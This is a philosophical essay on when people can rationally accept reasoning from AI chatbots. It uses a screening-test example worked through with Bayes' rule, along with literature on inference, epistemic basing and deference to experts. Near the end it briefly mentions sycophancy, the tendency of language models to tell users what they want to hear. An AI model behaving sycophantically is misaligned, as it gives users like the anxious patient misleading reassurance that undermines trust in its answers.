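# Rational reliance on AI reasoning: accepting arguments one can and cannot evaluate

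## What it means to outsource reasoning and to do so rationally

People outsource reasoning when they let another person or a system do the inferring behind a belief they hold. A patient does this by accepting a diagnosis, and a client by accepting a lawyer's reading of a contract. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) have expanded the practice because they supply reasoning along with answers, on almost any subject and within seconds. Many readers, though not all, would be unable to check that reasoning. Philosophers have long asked when it is rational to believe what witnesses, teachers and experts say, and the same question now arises about AI systems.

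### The screening-test case

Ana and Ben have each had a positive result from the same screening test for an illness. Ana knows probability theory and Ben does not. Each asks the same AI system how likely it is that they are ill, and each gets the same reply: only about 9%. The reply includes three figures. Of the people who take the test, 1% have the illness (the prevalence). The test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it (the sensitivity), and also for 9% of those who do not (the false-positive rate). Then comes the argument:

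- Of 1,000 people who take the test, 10 have the illness.
- Of those 10, 9 test positive.
- Of the 990 who do not have the illness, about 89 test positive anyway.
- So about 98 people test positive, and only 9 of them are ill. 9/98 is 9.2%.

The figures and the calculation come from *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011), which uses them for breast cancer screening. Gigerenzer gave the problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Of these, 60% answered that a woman with a positive result had an 80% to 90% chance of cancer, and 19% answered 1%.

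The argument is an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the probability of a claim once some piece of evidence is in. For the screening test it reads:

P(ill, given a positive result) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

The numerator is the share of all people who are ill and test positive. The denominator is the share who test positive, whether ill or not. The same number can be found more quickly with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.90/0.09 = 10, so a positive result is ten times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one. The odds of illness before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99 after a positive result, or 10 chances in 109, which is again 9.2%. The positive result is strong evidence, but the illness is still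 improbable because it was so rare to begin with.

Ana can evaluate this argument herself. She can see that the last step follows. She can also see that the 1% holds for people who come to screening with no particular reason to worry, which the argument leaves out. If she had gone because of symptoms that already put her chance of illness at 10%, the same positive result would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a 53% chance.

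Ben may well be able to follow the AI's argument, because it starts from counts of people rather than probabilities. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) showed that this makes the calculation simpler. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998) later found that physicians got the answer right in 10% of cases when they were given probabilities and in 46% when they were given counts, so even with counts they were wrong more often than right. But Ben cannot tell this argument from a bad one. If the AI had said that the test catches 90% of cases and that he therefore has a 90% chance of being ill, he would have found that just as convincing. Many gynaecologists appear to have reasoned in a similar way. Ben also wouldn't think to ask about symptoms.

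Yet Ana and Ben both come away believing that their chance of being ill is about 9%.

### Facts, verdicts and arguments

A person can take three kinds of thing from an AI system: a fact, a verdict, or an argument. A fact is something like the prevalence of the illness, which Ben could also look up elsewhere. A verdict is the conclusion the system states, which in Ben's case is about 9%. An argument is the set of premises and steps the system offers for its verdict.

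If Ben takes only a fact or a verdict, he just has to ask how good the source is, as he can with a weather forecast without knowing any meteorology. An argument seems to give him a further reason for belief, but he can't tell whether it really is one. An argument's quality also doesn't determine whether its verdict is true. For example, someone might reason that because the test misses 10% of cases, the chance of illness after a positive result must be 10%, which is nearly right even though the reasoning is nonsense.

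Evidence also suggests that people respond differently to an AI's recommendation when they see reasoning with it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers, who predicted from ratings of education and experience whether a candidate would get the job. Each participant made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some saw the recommendation alone, and others saw brief or extensive reasoning with it. Halfway through, participants also received a rating of the candidate's personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other ratings, and were told that the AI did not have it. From then on, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those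 who saw extensive reasoning. The new rating improved accuracy by 18.2% among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2% among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0% among those who saw extensive reasoning.

These are small effects in an artificial task, where a simple formula determined the right answers. People also relied on the AI less once they had information it lacked. In the first half, where the AI had the same information as the participants and used it better, the added agreement helped them modestly. Still, the AI's reasoning pushed people towards agreement both when agreeing helped them and when it didn't, and a sensible response to an argument should distinguish better between those cases.

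Some terms from the theory of knowledge help to describe exactly what Ana and Ben have got from the system. To believe something is to take it to be true, and belief comes in degrees, so Ben can be more or less sure of the 9%. A belief is justified when its holder is entitled to it, even if it later turns out to be false. Knowledge requires more than justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases of people who have justified true beliefs but lack knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls these cases convincing. The screening test would be a case of the same type if the system, which is usually right about such matters, had mistakenly doubled both the prevalence (to 2%) and the false-positive rate (to 18%). The calculation would still have given about 9%. Ben would have a true belief from a source he had good reason to trust,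 but he would be right by luck.

Deference is believing a conclusion because a source holds or states it, rather than because one grasps the reasons for it. Ben defers on everything. Ana defers on the three figures unless she looks them up, but not on the step from them to the 9%, so she and Ben differ in how much they defer. How far deference should go is disputed. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should weigh the output of a sufficiently reliable AI system together with their own reasons, against the view that the output should replace those reasons.

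### Four senses of "rational"

Philosophers and economists use "rational" in at least four senses, and Ben's belief in the 9% can be rational in one sense but not in another.

Many philosophers hold that a rational belief is one that fits the believer's evidence. Evidentialism applies this idea to justification. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "a belief is justified to the degree it fits S's evidence", where S is the believer. Ben's evidence includes the fact that the system gave this answer and whatever he knows about how often the system is right. It does not include the force of the mathematics, because he cannot judge it. If he has read that such systems do very well on textbook probability, his belief fits his evidence well, but he has very little to go on if he knows only that the reply looked tidy and had numbers in it.

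Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it. According to Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", a belief is justified if that process yields true beliefs well over half the time, though not necessarily always. Ben's process is to read the system's answer and believe it. If the system gets 98 of 100 such questions right, this process is reliable, even if Ben has never wondered whether it is. Many people find this standard too generous, and a case by Laurence BonJour shows why. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is not justified. Ben is in a similar position if he knows nothing about the system's record. Some reliabilists respond to the objection by requiring a further condition besides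 reliability.

Goldman's theory also poses a problem for Ana. Good inference is only conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to give true conclusions if its premises are true. Goldman therefore added a separate principle that a belief formed by inference is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it starts from are justified. Ana's calculation is flawless, but it doesn't justify her beliefs about the prevalence, the sensitivity or the false-positive rate, all of which she got from the same source as Ben.

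The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes coherence as a property of combinations of attitudes, which one can assess without knowing anything about the person's evidence or situation. Suppose Ben accepts the 9% figure but still believes that a person who tests positive on a test with 90% sensitivity is almost certainly ill. The two beliefs conflict, so he is irrational in this sense whichever of them is correct, and he could restore coherence by dropping either one. Coherence is therefore not much of an achievement here. If Ben had accepted the bad argument for 90% and adjusted the rest of his opinions to match, he would have been perfectly coherent and badly wrong. Someone who honestly overrates the evidence for a belief can also be coherent, and Ben is likely to make that mistake with a fluent argument.

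Philosophers disagree about whether coherence and responsiveness to evidence are two kinds of rationality. Some philosophers of action, including John Broome, use the word only for coherence, while others try to reduce one kind to the other. Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons?* defends a deep distinction between them. There is more agreement about the rationality of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists count a failure to respond to one's evidence as a failure of rationality, and few now think that rationality consists only of coherence.

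Finally, relying on a source can be a sensible policy, given how much time one has and how much is at stake. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for standards that suit agents with limited information and limited ability to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why such standards are needed. To comply fully with the theory of rational choice, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Simon proposed satisficing, which means deciding beforehand what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

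If Ben were only curious about screening tests, believing the chatbot would surely be good enough. But he has had a positive result, and if he takes "only 9%" as permission to skip the follow-up examination, a mistake could leave him with an untreated illness. Checking the answer is also easier than it looks. After one session in which Gigerenzer taught the method of counting people, 87% of the gynaecologists could solve such problems. Ben might need longer, since he isn't a gynaecologist, but he could also telephone the clinic. "I had no time to learn this" is therefore a weaker excuse for him than for someone who relies on an AI's proof in algebraic geometry.

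If Ben has never thought about the system's record but happens to use a very good system, his method is reliable but his evidence is poor. If he has instead read careful tests showing that the system is excellent, but the company has since replaced it with a worse one without telling anyone, his belief fits his evidence but his method is unreliable.

This account does not depend on whether AI systems "really" reason. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents language models as producing text that often cannot be told apart from human judgment, through a mechanism that is not judgment. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reply in effect that working through a problem step by step and correcting oneself along the way can count as reasoning even without understanding, though they concede that the result is brittle. *The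 Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) denies current AI "reflective reason" but still treats it as reliable enough for people to outsource their reasoning to it on a large scale. Ana and Ben need to know what they may do with the output, and nine divided by 98 is 9.2% whatever did the calculation. The inner workings matter indirectly, because a brittle reasoner makes unusual mistakes in unexpected places, but people can study how and how often a system fails without settling what reasoning is.

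### Three proposed conditions

Three things look as though they might separate rational outsourcing from the other kind.

Independent competence is the ability to judge an argument's premises, steps and omissions without the system's help. Ana has a good deal of it for the screening test and Ben has almost none. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, proposes a similar standard for researchers who use AI in their papers. They must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim that the AI's output has shaped. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning, even if they could not have produced it from scratch. Ana meets that standard even if she would never have thought to count false positives. But Mirończuk is concerned with what an author needs to take responsibility for a published claim, and it is not obvious that someone who only wants to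 know how worried to be must meet the same standard.

Awareness of limits means knowing how often and in what ways the system goes wrong on the kind of question at hand. Ben could know this without knowing any mathematics, just as a driver can know that a satnav is unreliable on farm tracks without knowing how it plans a route.

A person deliberately adopts a system's output when they rely on it knowingly, for a reason, and would stop if they saw signs of error. The opposite is absorption by default, in which a person comes to hold the output as their own view without having decided to rely on it. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) discusses "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

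Each of these hypothesized conditions might be necessary for rational reliance, sufficient for it, or neither. If independent competence is necessary, Ben is irrational to rely on the system however good it is, and by the same standard most people are irrational in most of what they believe about medicine, tax law and the age of the universe. If it is sufficient, Ana can rely on the system rationally without knowing anything about it, even though she took three figures from it on trust. A condition is not necessary if even one person clearly relies rationally without meeting it, and not sufficient if even one person clearly meets it but relies irrationally.

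The answer may well depend on what "rational" means. If rationality requires only a reliable method, awareness of limits is unnecessary, since Norman's method is reliable and he knows nothing about it. But that awareness is very hard to do without if a belief has to fit one's evidence. One condition might also make up for another. Ben might get by with less knowledge of probability theory than Ana has if he knew precisely how often the system fails on questions like his.

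## Accepting an argument one can evaluate

Ana and Ben read the same four lines from the AI system and reach the same number. But Ana seems to have worked out her chance of being ill, with some help, while Ben has only learned what the answer is. Ben may also have read the lines in order and then believed the last one, so that can't be the difference between them.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

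In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what a person does when they infer one thing from others. In his main example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet.

Inferring one belief from another requires more than the first causing the second. Boghossian borrows a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and then believes that his shirt has a stain on it. Seeing Aline led to the belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. Boghossian also imagines a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, every time, "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". Here the first thought causes the second directly, but he still isn't reasoning.

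Boghossian draws the missing condition from the logician Gottlob Frege and calls it the taking condition. To infer, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. On this view, inference is something people do to find out what follows from what they already believe.

The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Boghossian imagines someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The inference would never lead from truth to falsehood, but no ordinary person could make it, because nobody can see the axioms as supporting the theorem except through Andrew Wiles's proof.

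Ana meets the condition in the screening test case. She sees that if 98 people test positive and 9 of them are ill, then 9 in 98 of those who test positive are ill, and that is why she believes it.

Hlobil (2019) argues in *Inferring by Attaching Force* that nobody can acquire a "taking" just by accepting someone's word. If he is right, the AI system couldn't give Ben one by telling him that the premises support the conclusion. Hlobil's example is a conversation between two mathematicians. G. H. Hardy told Srinivasa Ramanujan that his cab had the dull number 1729, and Ramanujan replied that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hlobil supposes for the sake of the example that Ramanujan saw this in a single step. If Ramanujan had told Hardy that the conclusion followed, Hardy still couldn't have taken that step himself.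 He could only have reached the conclusion by adding a premise that he believed on Ramanujan's word.

Ben can do the same with the AI. He can reason that the answer is probably 9% because the system's output cites these lines in support of 9% and the system is usually right. This inference is reasonable if the system is in fact usually right, but it differs from Ana's.

The taking condition is easy to meet. Boghossian deliberately leaves room for bad reasoning, so a person can infer a conclusion even when the premises don't support it. If Ben follows the counting and it seems to him that the last line comes from the others, he has inferred it. He would also have inferred the 90% from the bad argument that the test catches 90% of cases. *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (Pavese, 2021) separates whether the premises support the conclusion from whether the reasoner has good grounds for drawing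 it. In the argument for 9%, the premises do support the conclusion, but Ben's grounds for drawing it are much weaker than Ana's, since he would have drawn the wrong conclusion just as readily.

A person can have good grounds for accepting an argument without knowing much theory. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) holds that good reasoners have some appreciation that the conclusion follows, but he allows that they may not know which principle makes it follow. Ana, for example, can have good grounds without knowing the name of Bayes' rule.

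### Carroll's regress

The main difficulty for the taking condition comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles writes down two premises from Euclid: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the claim that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that claim too and adds it to the list as a third premise. The Tortoise agrees, but points out that he hasn't yet accepted that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding to the list, which has reached a thousand and one steps.

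The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose that taking her premises to support the 9% means also believing that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. If that claim is one more premise, she needs to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion too. That requires another claim, and so on forever, so nobody could infer anything.

Many philosophers respond by distinguishing premises from rules. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, reads Carroll as showing that we can't treat every rule of inference as another premise. On this view Ana follows a rule rather than believing an additional claim. Boghossian likes this idea but finds a regress in it too, because following a rule already seems to involve inference. Someone whose rule is to answer every email immediately seems to reason that the rule covers emails, that this is an email, and that they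 must therefore answer it. In 2012 he concluded that philosophers may have to accept rule-following as something they cannot analyse further.

By 2018 Boghossian had become more optimistic. He points out that a tennis player can intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and that this general intention controls the stroke without any reasoning in between. Taking the premises to support a conclusion might control the inference in the same way. He thinks this taking comes from intuition, in that it just strikes a person that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Hlobil denies that the taking is a separate state. On his view, judging that it is raining already involves taking that to be true, without a second judgment about truth, and inferring likewise already involves taking the premises to support the conclusion.

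Others would give up the condition, as Wright (2012) concludes in his comments on Boghossian. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that children can reason although they may have no concept of support. They also object that it is unclear what would make it rational to take the premises to support the conclusion, or how doing so would lead anyone to draw the conclusion. They consider weaker conditions, such as requiring that the reasoner *not* take the premises to fail to support the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference.

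Nobody has settled this dispute, but it matters less to Ana than one might expect. Even McHugh and Way agree that it would be highly irrational, and perhaps impossible, to draw a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it. On all these views, the reader has to make the step. An AI system can split a difficult step into ten small ones, which often helps a great deal, but adding "and this follows" to each doesn't get the reader from one to the next. Peter Winch drew a similar lesson from Carroll, writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

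### Having reasons and believing because of them

Ana could understand the argument perfectly and still not believe the 9% because of it. She might believe it because it is good news.

Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, describes two students who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams. Both believe they will get an A, one because of this evidence and the other because he hopes so. Their evidence is equally good, but the first student's belief seems better. The second student's belief lacks the link to the evidence that philosophers call the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

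There are several accounts of the link. Causal theories require the reason to produce or sustain the belief in the right way, which brings back cases like the dropped coffee. Doxastic theories require the believer to think that the reason is a good one. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to the view that thinking so is enough. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be strange to conclude that his belief about where he left his shoes now rests on his belief in God. Ben would be in a similar position if his only reason for thinking the counting argument was good was that the AI had said so.

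*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) mentions another account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. This gives Ana a useful but imperfect test. She can ask whether she would drop the 9% if she found a flaw in the argument, and whether she would have believed 53% if an equally good argument had led to it.

### Four abilities

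Independent competence covers at least four abilities: producing an argument from scratch, going through its steps and finding that each seems to follow from the last, detecting a false step, and noticing when the argument omits a relevant consideration.

People often have some of these without the others. Ben can follow the argument for 9% but can't detect a false step, since he also thinks he follows the argument for 90%. Someone who could never calculate the right answer might still reject the 90% because the argument for it leaves out how common the illness is. That argument would give 90% even for an illness that nobody has, when every positive result would be false. A receptionist at the clinic who can't do the calculation might ask whether Ana had symptoms, because the clinic sends patients with symptoms to a different doctor, while a statistician who knows the whole argument by heart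 might never think to ask.

Ana has all four abilities, at least for this problem. She goes through the AI's reply and checks that 10 in 1,000 is 1%, that 9 in 10 is 90%, that 9% of 990 is about 89, and that 9/98 is 9.2%. Nothing is wrong. Then she remembers why she took the test. She had symptoms. Among people with symptoms like hers the illness is much more common, and her best guess is that about 10% of them have it. So she does the calculation again:

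- Of 1,000 people like her, 100 have the illness.
- Of those 100, 90 test positive.
- Of the 900 who do not have the illness, 81 test positive anyway.
- So 171 people test positive, and 90 of them are ill. 90/171 is about 53%.

Every step in the AI's argument is true of the people it describes, but Ana isn't one of them. Someone who could only follow the steps, even someone who could catch every false one, would have found the argument convincing and left with 9% instead of 53%.

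Ana's own answer is rough. If the right starting figure is 5%, her chance of being ill is about 34%, and if it is 20%, her chance is about 71%. She can work out how much the figure matters, but she needs to get the figure itself from a doctor or a good study. Her calculation also assumes that the test works as well on people with symptoms as on everyone else, which may not be true. She could easily have missed this assumption, even though she had just caught a bigger omission.

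She could usefully have asked the AI to list everything its argument took for granted, and the list might well have included the symptoms. But Pavese argues that no reasoning can state all its presuppositions. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red and concludes that a substance is an acid assumes that the test is valid. The chemist can add that as a premise, but the longer argument will again rely on something that isn't among its premises. So no list of assumptions completely replaces a reader who knows something about the subject.

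Checking an argument is often easier than producing it. Few people could find both ways of writing 1729 as a sum of two positive cubes without some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them in a minute. Confirming that no smaller number can be written in two such ways takes longer, because the reader has to list the sums of two positive cubes below 1729, of which there are at most 66, and make sure that none appears twice. Sometimes checking is no easier than producing, as when someone checks the total of a long column of figures in the usual way, by adding it up again.

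Checking an argument saves the least work, compared with writing it, when the reader has to look for omissions. To be confident that nothing important is missing, the reader needs a fairly good idea of what the complete argument would contain, and someone who knows that much could probably have written most of it.

### Readers who don't check, check late or check badly

Suppose Ana had accepted the argument in the reply without checking it, although she could have. Does her ability to check it make her acceptance any more rational?

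If a friend later asks why she believes the 9% figure, she may look at the reply again and explain the counting, but that doesn't turn the argument into her reasoning. Boghossian rejects the idea that a reason is someone's reason because they would cite it if asked. What people say afterwards can be very good evidence of why they came to believe something, but saying it can't make it the reason they believed it.

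Under the philosopher Marshall Swain's more generous theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it, so long as the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Perhaps the counting would have convinced Ana if the AI's say-so hadn't. But the theory seems to allow too many reasons. Joseph Tolliver gave the example of a student who measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate the period (the time a full swing takes). She could also have calculated the length from the period, so Swain's theory seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, when it actually rests on her measurement.

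Still, Ana's competence helps even when she reads quickly, because she is likely to notice a gross error as long as she does read the lines. Suppose that out of 100 replies like this one, 90 are sound, 5 contain a gross error and 5 contain a subtle one. Ben accepts them all, so 90% of what he accepts is sound. Ana, skimming, notices 4 of the 5 gross errors and none of the subtle ones, so 90 of the 96 replies she accepts are sound, or 94%. If she checked properly and caught all the gross errors and 4 of the 5 subtle ones, she would accept 91 replies, of which 99% would be sound.

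So Ana's failure to notice anything wrong on the train is only weak evidence that the reply is sound, and it does little to rule out subtle errors or omissions. It is weaker still if she read only the verdict. It also depends on her first impressions being reliable. Before their training, most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would probably have found the correct answer more alarming than the wrong one. A reliabilist could give Ana credit for her sense of alarm even if she had never thought about it, while an evidentialist would want her to have some reason to think that she would notice a mistake.

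Ana's ability to evaluate the argument may also count against her. The philosopher Mark Richard, whom Boghossian discusses, thinks that many conclusions just appear in people's minds, and that people are responsible for whether they keep them, much as a head of quality control is responsible for defective products she didn't make. Boghossian replies that deciding whether to keep a conclusion takes explicit reasoning about whether it follows. On either view, Ana could have checked the argument in a couple of minutes, and a mistake might leave an illness untreated. Ben is harder to blame for not checking, because he couldn't have done so.

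Now suppose Ana accepts the 9% on the train and checks the argument that evening. Her belief came from the AI's say-so, but a reason can sustain a belief that it didn't produce. On Ye's theory, for example, a person can acquire a belief first and base it on a reason later. If the argument would keep Ana convinced even after she learned that the AI was unreliable, she now believes the 9% because of the argument.

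Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer is harder. The lawyer's client has apparently committed eight murders. The lawyer reads the cards, in which he has absolute faith, and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but correct line of reasoning that shows the same thing. He recognises that it is correct, but he, like everyone else, so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the reasoning alone would not have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the reasoning can give him knowledge anyway. Alvin Goldman disagrees, since the lawyer believes in his client's innocence only because of the cards.

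Goldman's verdict seems better for people who check an AI's argument late. Ana's check that evening supports the 9% only if she would have given it up after finding a mistake. If she would have, it doesn't matter much that she checked late.

Checking late carries a risk, though. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, warns that people who think something through with a language model may too readily accept its wording as an expression of their own thought. The AI's reply is about people who take the test. Once Ana accepts it as a description of her own situation, she may check the arithmetic carefully and never think of her symptoms.

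Readers can also check an argument and get it wrong. Ben might go through the argument for 90% line by line and feel sure that it holds. By Boghossian's standard he has reasoned for himself, so the conclusion is his own, but it is badly wrong. He would have done better to defer to a reliable system. Feelings of clarity can mislead anyone, so a reader needs other evidence, such as having solved similar problems and found that the answers were right.

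### Arguments one would never have found

Someone might object that if Ana would never have thought of counting people, the argument can't be her own, however carefully she checks it. On this view, she differs from Ben only in being more attentive.

But almost everyone learned almost all of their reasoning from other people. Few schoolchildren would have invented long division or proved Pythagoras' theorem on their own, and we don't normally say they defer to their teacher every time they divide. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists didn't invent the counting method either, but most could use it after training. If people could call an argument their own only when they could have found it themselves, hardly any mathematician who has worked through Wiles's proof could count Fermat's Last Theorem among their own conclusions.

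This is compatible with Hlobil's claim that Ramanujan could not have given Hardy the ability to make the step just by telling him it was a good one. Hlobil does not deny that hearing someone else's inference can prompt a person to make it, or that training can teach them to. A teacher can point to the 89 healthy people who test positive and wait until the student sees why they matter. An AI system can do the same for Ana, and once she sees why they matter, she no longer needs to take the system's word for that step.

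Finding an argument oneself doesn't reliably prevent the mistakes that readers make, which weakens the objection. It often helps, because someone who has tried several approaches knows where they fail. But a doctor who works out the 9% unaided can still forget to ask Ana whether she had symptoms.

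## Believing a conclusion one cannot check

Ben cannot check the AI system's argument for the 9% figure, so if he is entitled to believe that figure, it must be because of its source. He is in the same position with much of what he believes. He is sure that smoking causes lung cancer, but he has never read a study of it and couldn't tell a good study from a poor one. Philosophers have a well-developed defence of beliefs like these, though they built it with human experts in mind.

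### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that they can be rational anyway:

- An expert has good reasons to believe a claim, in the form of facts and sound arguments that bear on whether it is true.
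- A layperson lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that the expert has it, for instance because the expert has carried out the inquiry that the question requires.
- The layperson therefore has good reasons to believe the claim.

Hardwig accepts the last step even if the layperson could never learn to do the inquiry, cannot judge the expert's evidence and might not understand it. He himself, for example, believes relativity theory but suspects that he could never get the evidence for it, because he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

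His main defence of this step is that rejecting it has implausible consequences. If people could rationally believe only what they themselves had evidence for, a large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, because such a culture contains far more knowledge than one person can learn. People would also become less rational as that knowledge grew. A determined sceptic could accept both consequences, but would then have trouble explaining why it makes sense to see a doctor.

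Instead of deferring, Ben could form his own opinion of his test result, perhaps after reading a little about screening, but that opinion would rest on much less inquiry than a doctor's. Hardwig argues that someone who tried to be independent about everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Refusing to defer is therefore often less rational than deferring, and Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert. The layperson can raise an objection, and it may even be a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is. Patients do know things about themselves that their doctors don't, so deferring works only if they tell their doctors those things.

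A layperson may still refuse to defer to an expert who stands to gain from the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. If experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, Hardwig recommends suspending judgement where possible. Asking one expert about another may help rank them, but the layperson then depends on both.

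A layperson's reasons for trusting an expert seem to be evidence for the expert's claim, although Hardwig denies this on the grounds that the case for the claim is no stronger once the layperson has heard about the expert. Suppose a doctor tells 95% of patients with harmless lumps that their lump is harmless, and mistakenly tells 5% of the other patients the same. Her word then has a likelihood ratio of 19, so it is surely evidence that a lump is harmless. Hardwig is right, though, that the layperson adds nothing to the expert's case. When the doctor tells Ben that his lump is harmless, Ben gains evidence, but the medical case is no stronger, and if he tells ten friends, their agreement adds nothing to what the doctor said. Hardwig says that most of his argument still holds if one grants only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

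Hardwig also asks whether such beliefs can be knowledge. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. No one person could have done the experiment. He argues that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community as a whole knows what no single member does. He leaves the choice to the reader.

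### Testifier, instrument or neither

Hardwig's argument requires a source that has good reasons for its claims. A language model probably lacks such reasons, at least in the sense that a doctor has them, so the argument does not apply to AI without changes. The changes it needs depend on what kind of source an AI system is.

One could treat the system as a testifier, someone who tells others things. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states. But he makes a good case for reasoning about them *as if* they were human testifiers, much as a chemist can reason about molecules using wooden balls and sticks. Bell takes his conditions for a good model from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The model must resemble the real thing in observable ways, those resemblances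 must produce the feature of interest, and no known difference may interfere.

Bell applies this to choosing between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field. With human experts, the choice depends on factors like their track records and biases, because these affect how likely each expert is to be right. AI systems have track records too, and gaps in their training data can act like biases. Their lack of beliefs makes no difference to this choice, so the advice about human experts also applies to them. It would not apply to a question that depended on sincerity, or on the fact that a human expert suffers for being wrong.

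If Ben takes this approach, he can ask roughly what he would ask about a doctor, though he has to adapt some of Hardwig's exceptions. The system has no colleagues to protect, but the company that built it has interests. Bell also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If Ben asks "It's only about 9%, isn't it?", a yes is weaker evidence than the same figure given in reply to a neutral question.

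Alternatively, the system may be an instrument. People can rationally believe a thermometer's reading even though the thermometer has no reasons for it. Hardwig's own example already involved machines, since the physicists looked at about two and a half million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and ran the results through computers to isolate 47 that mattered. If the system is an instrument, Ben needs good reasons to think that its answers to questions like his are usually right, but he doesn't need to think that the system has good reasons for them. Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and Ben's chain can end with the people who compared the system's answers with known ones.

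This is the simplest repair, and it implies that the user should look for test results. But a thermometer measures one quantity, whereas a chatbot will answer questions on almost anything, so tests on textbook probability reveal little about how reliable its answers on tax law are. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot also offers arguments and replies to follow-up questions, and people may respond to its arguments and replies as they would to a person's.

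Those differences are the best reason for saying that an AI system is neither. The philosopher Ori Freiman uses the term "AI-testimony" for output that states something, comes about without direct human involvement and strikes people much as human testimony does. Bell objects that definitions like this can exclude the wrong cases. If a student generates several essays with language models and hands one in, the professor may learn something from it, but because the student selected it, it may not count as AI-testimony. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, reaches a more practical result. Under limited conditions a language model can be a credible expert, but it can't be a credible ordinary testifier. With people this would be a strange combination, since someone who trusts a cardiologist about hearts would normally also believe her when she says that the main road is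 closed. If DuVall is right, Ben may rely on the system for the kinds of question on which it qualifies as an expert, but he shouldn't give it the everyday trust he gives a neighbour. (Whether even the neighbour deserves trust by default is a separate dispute.)

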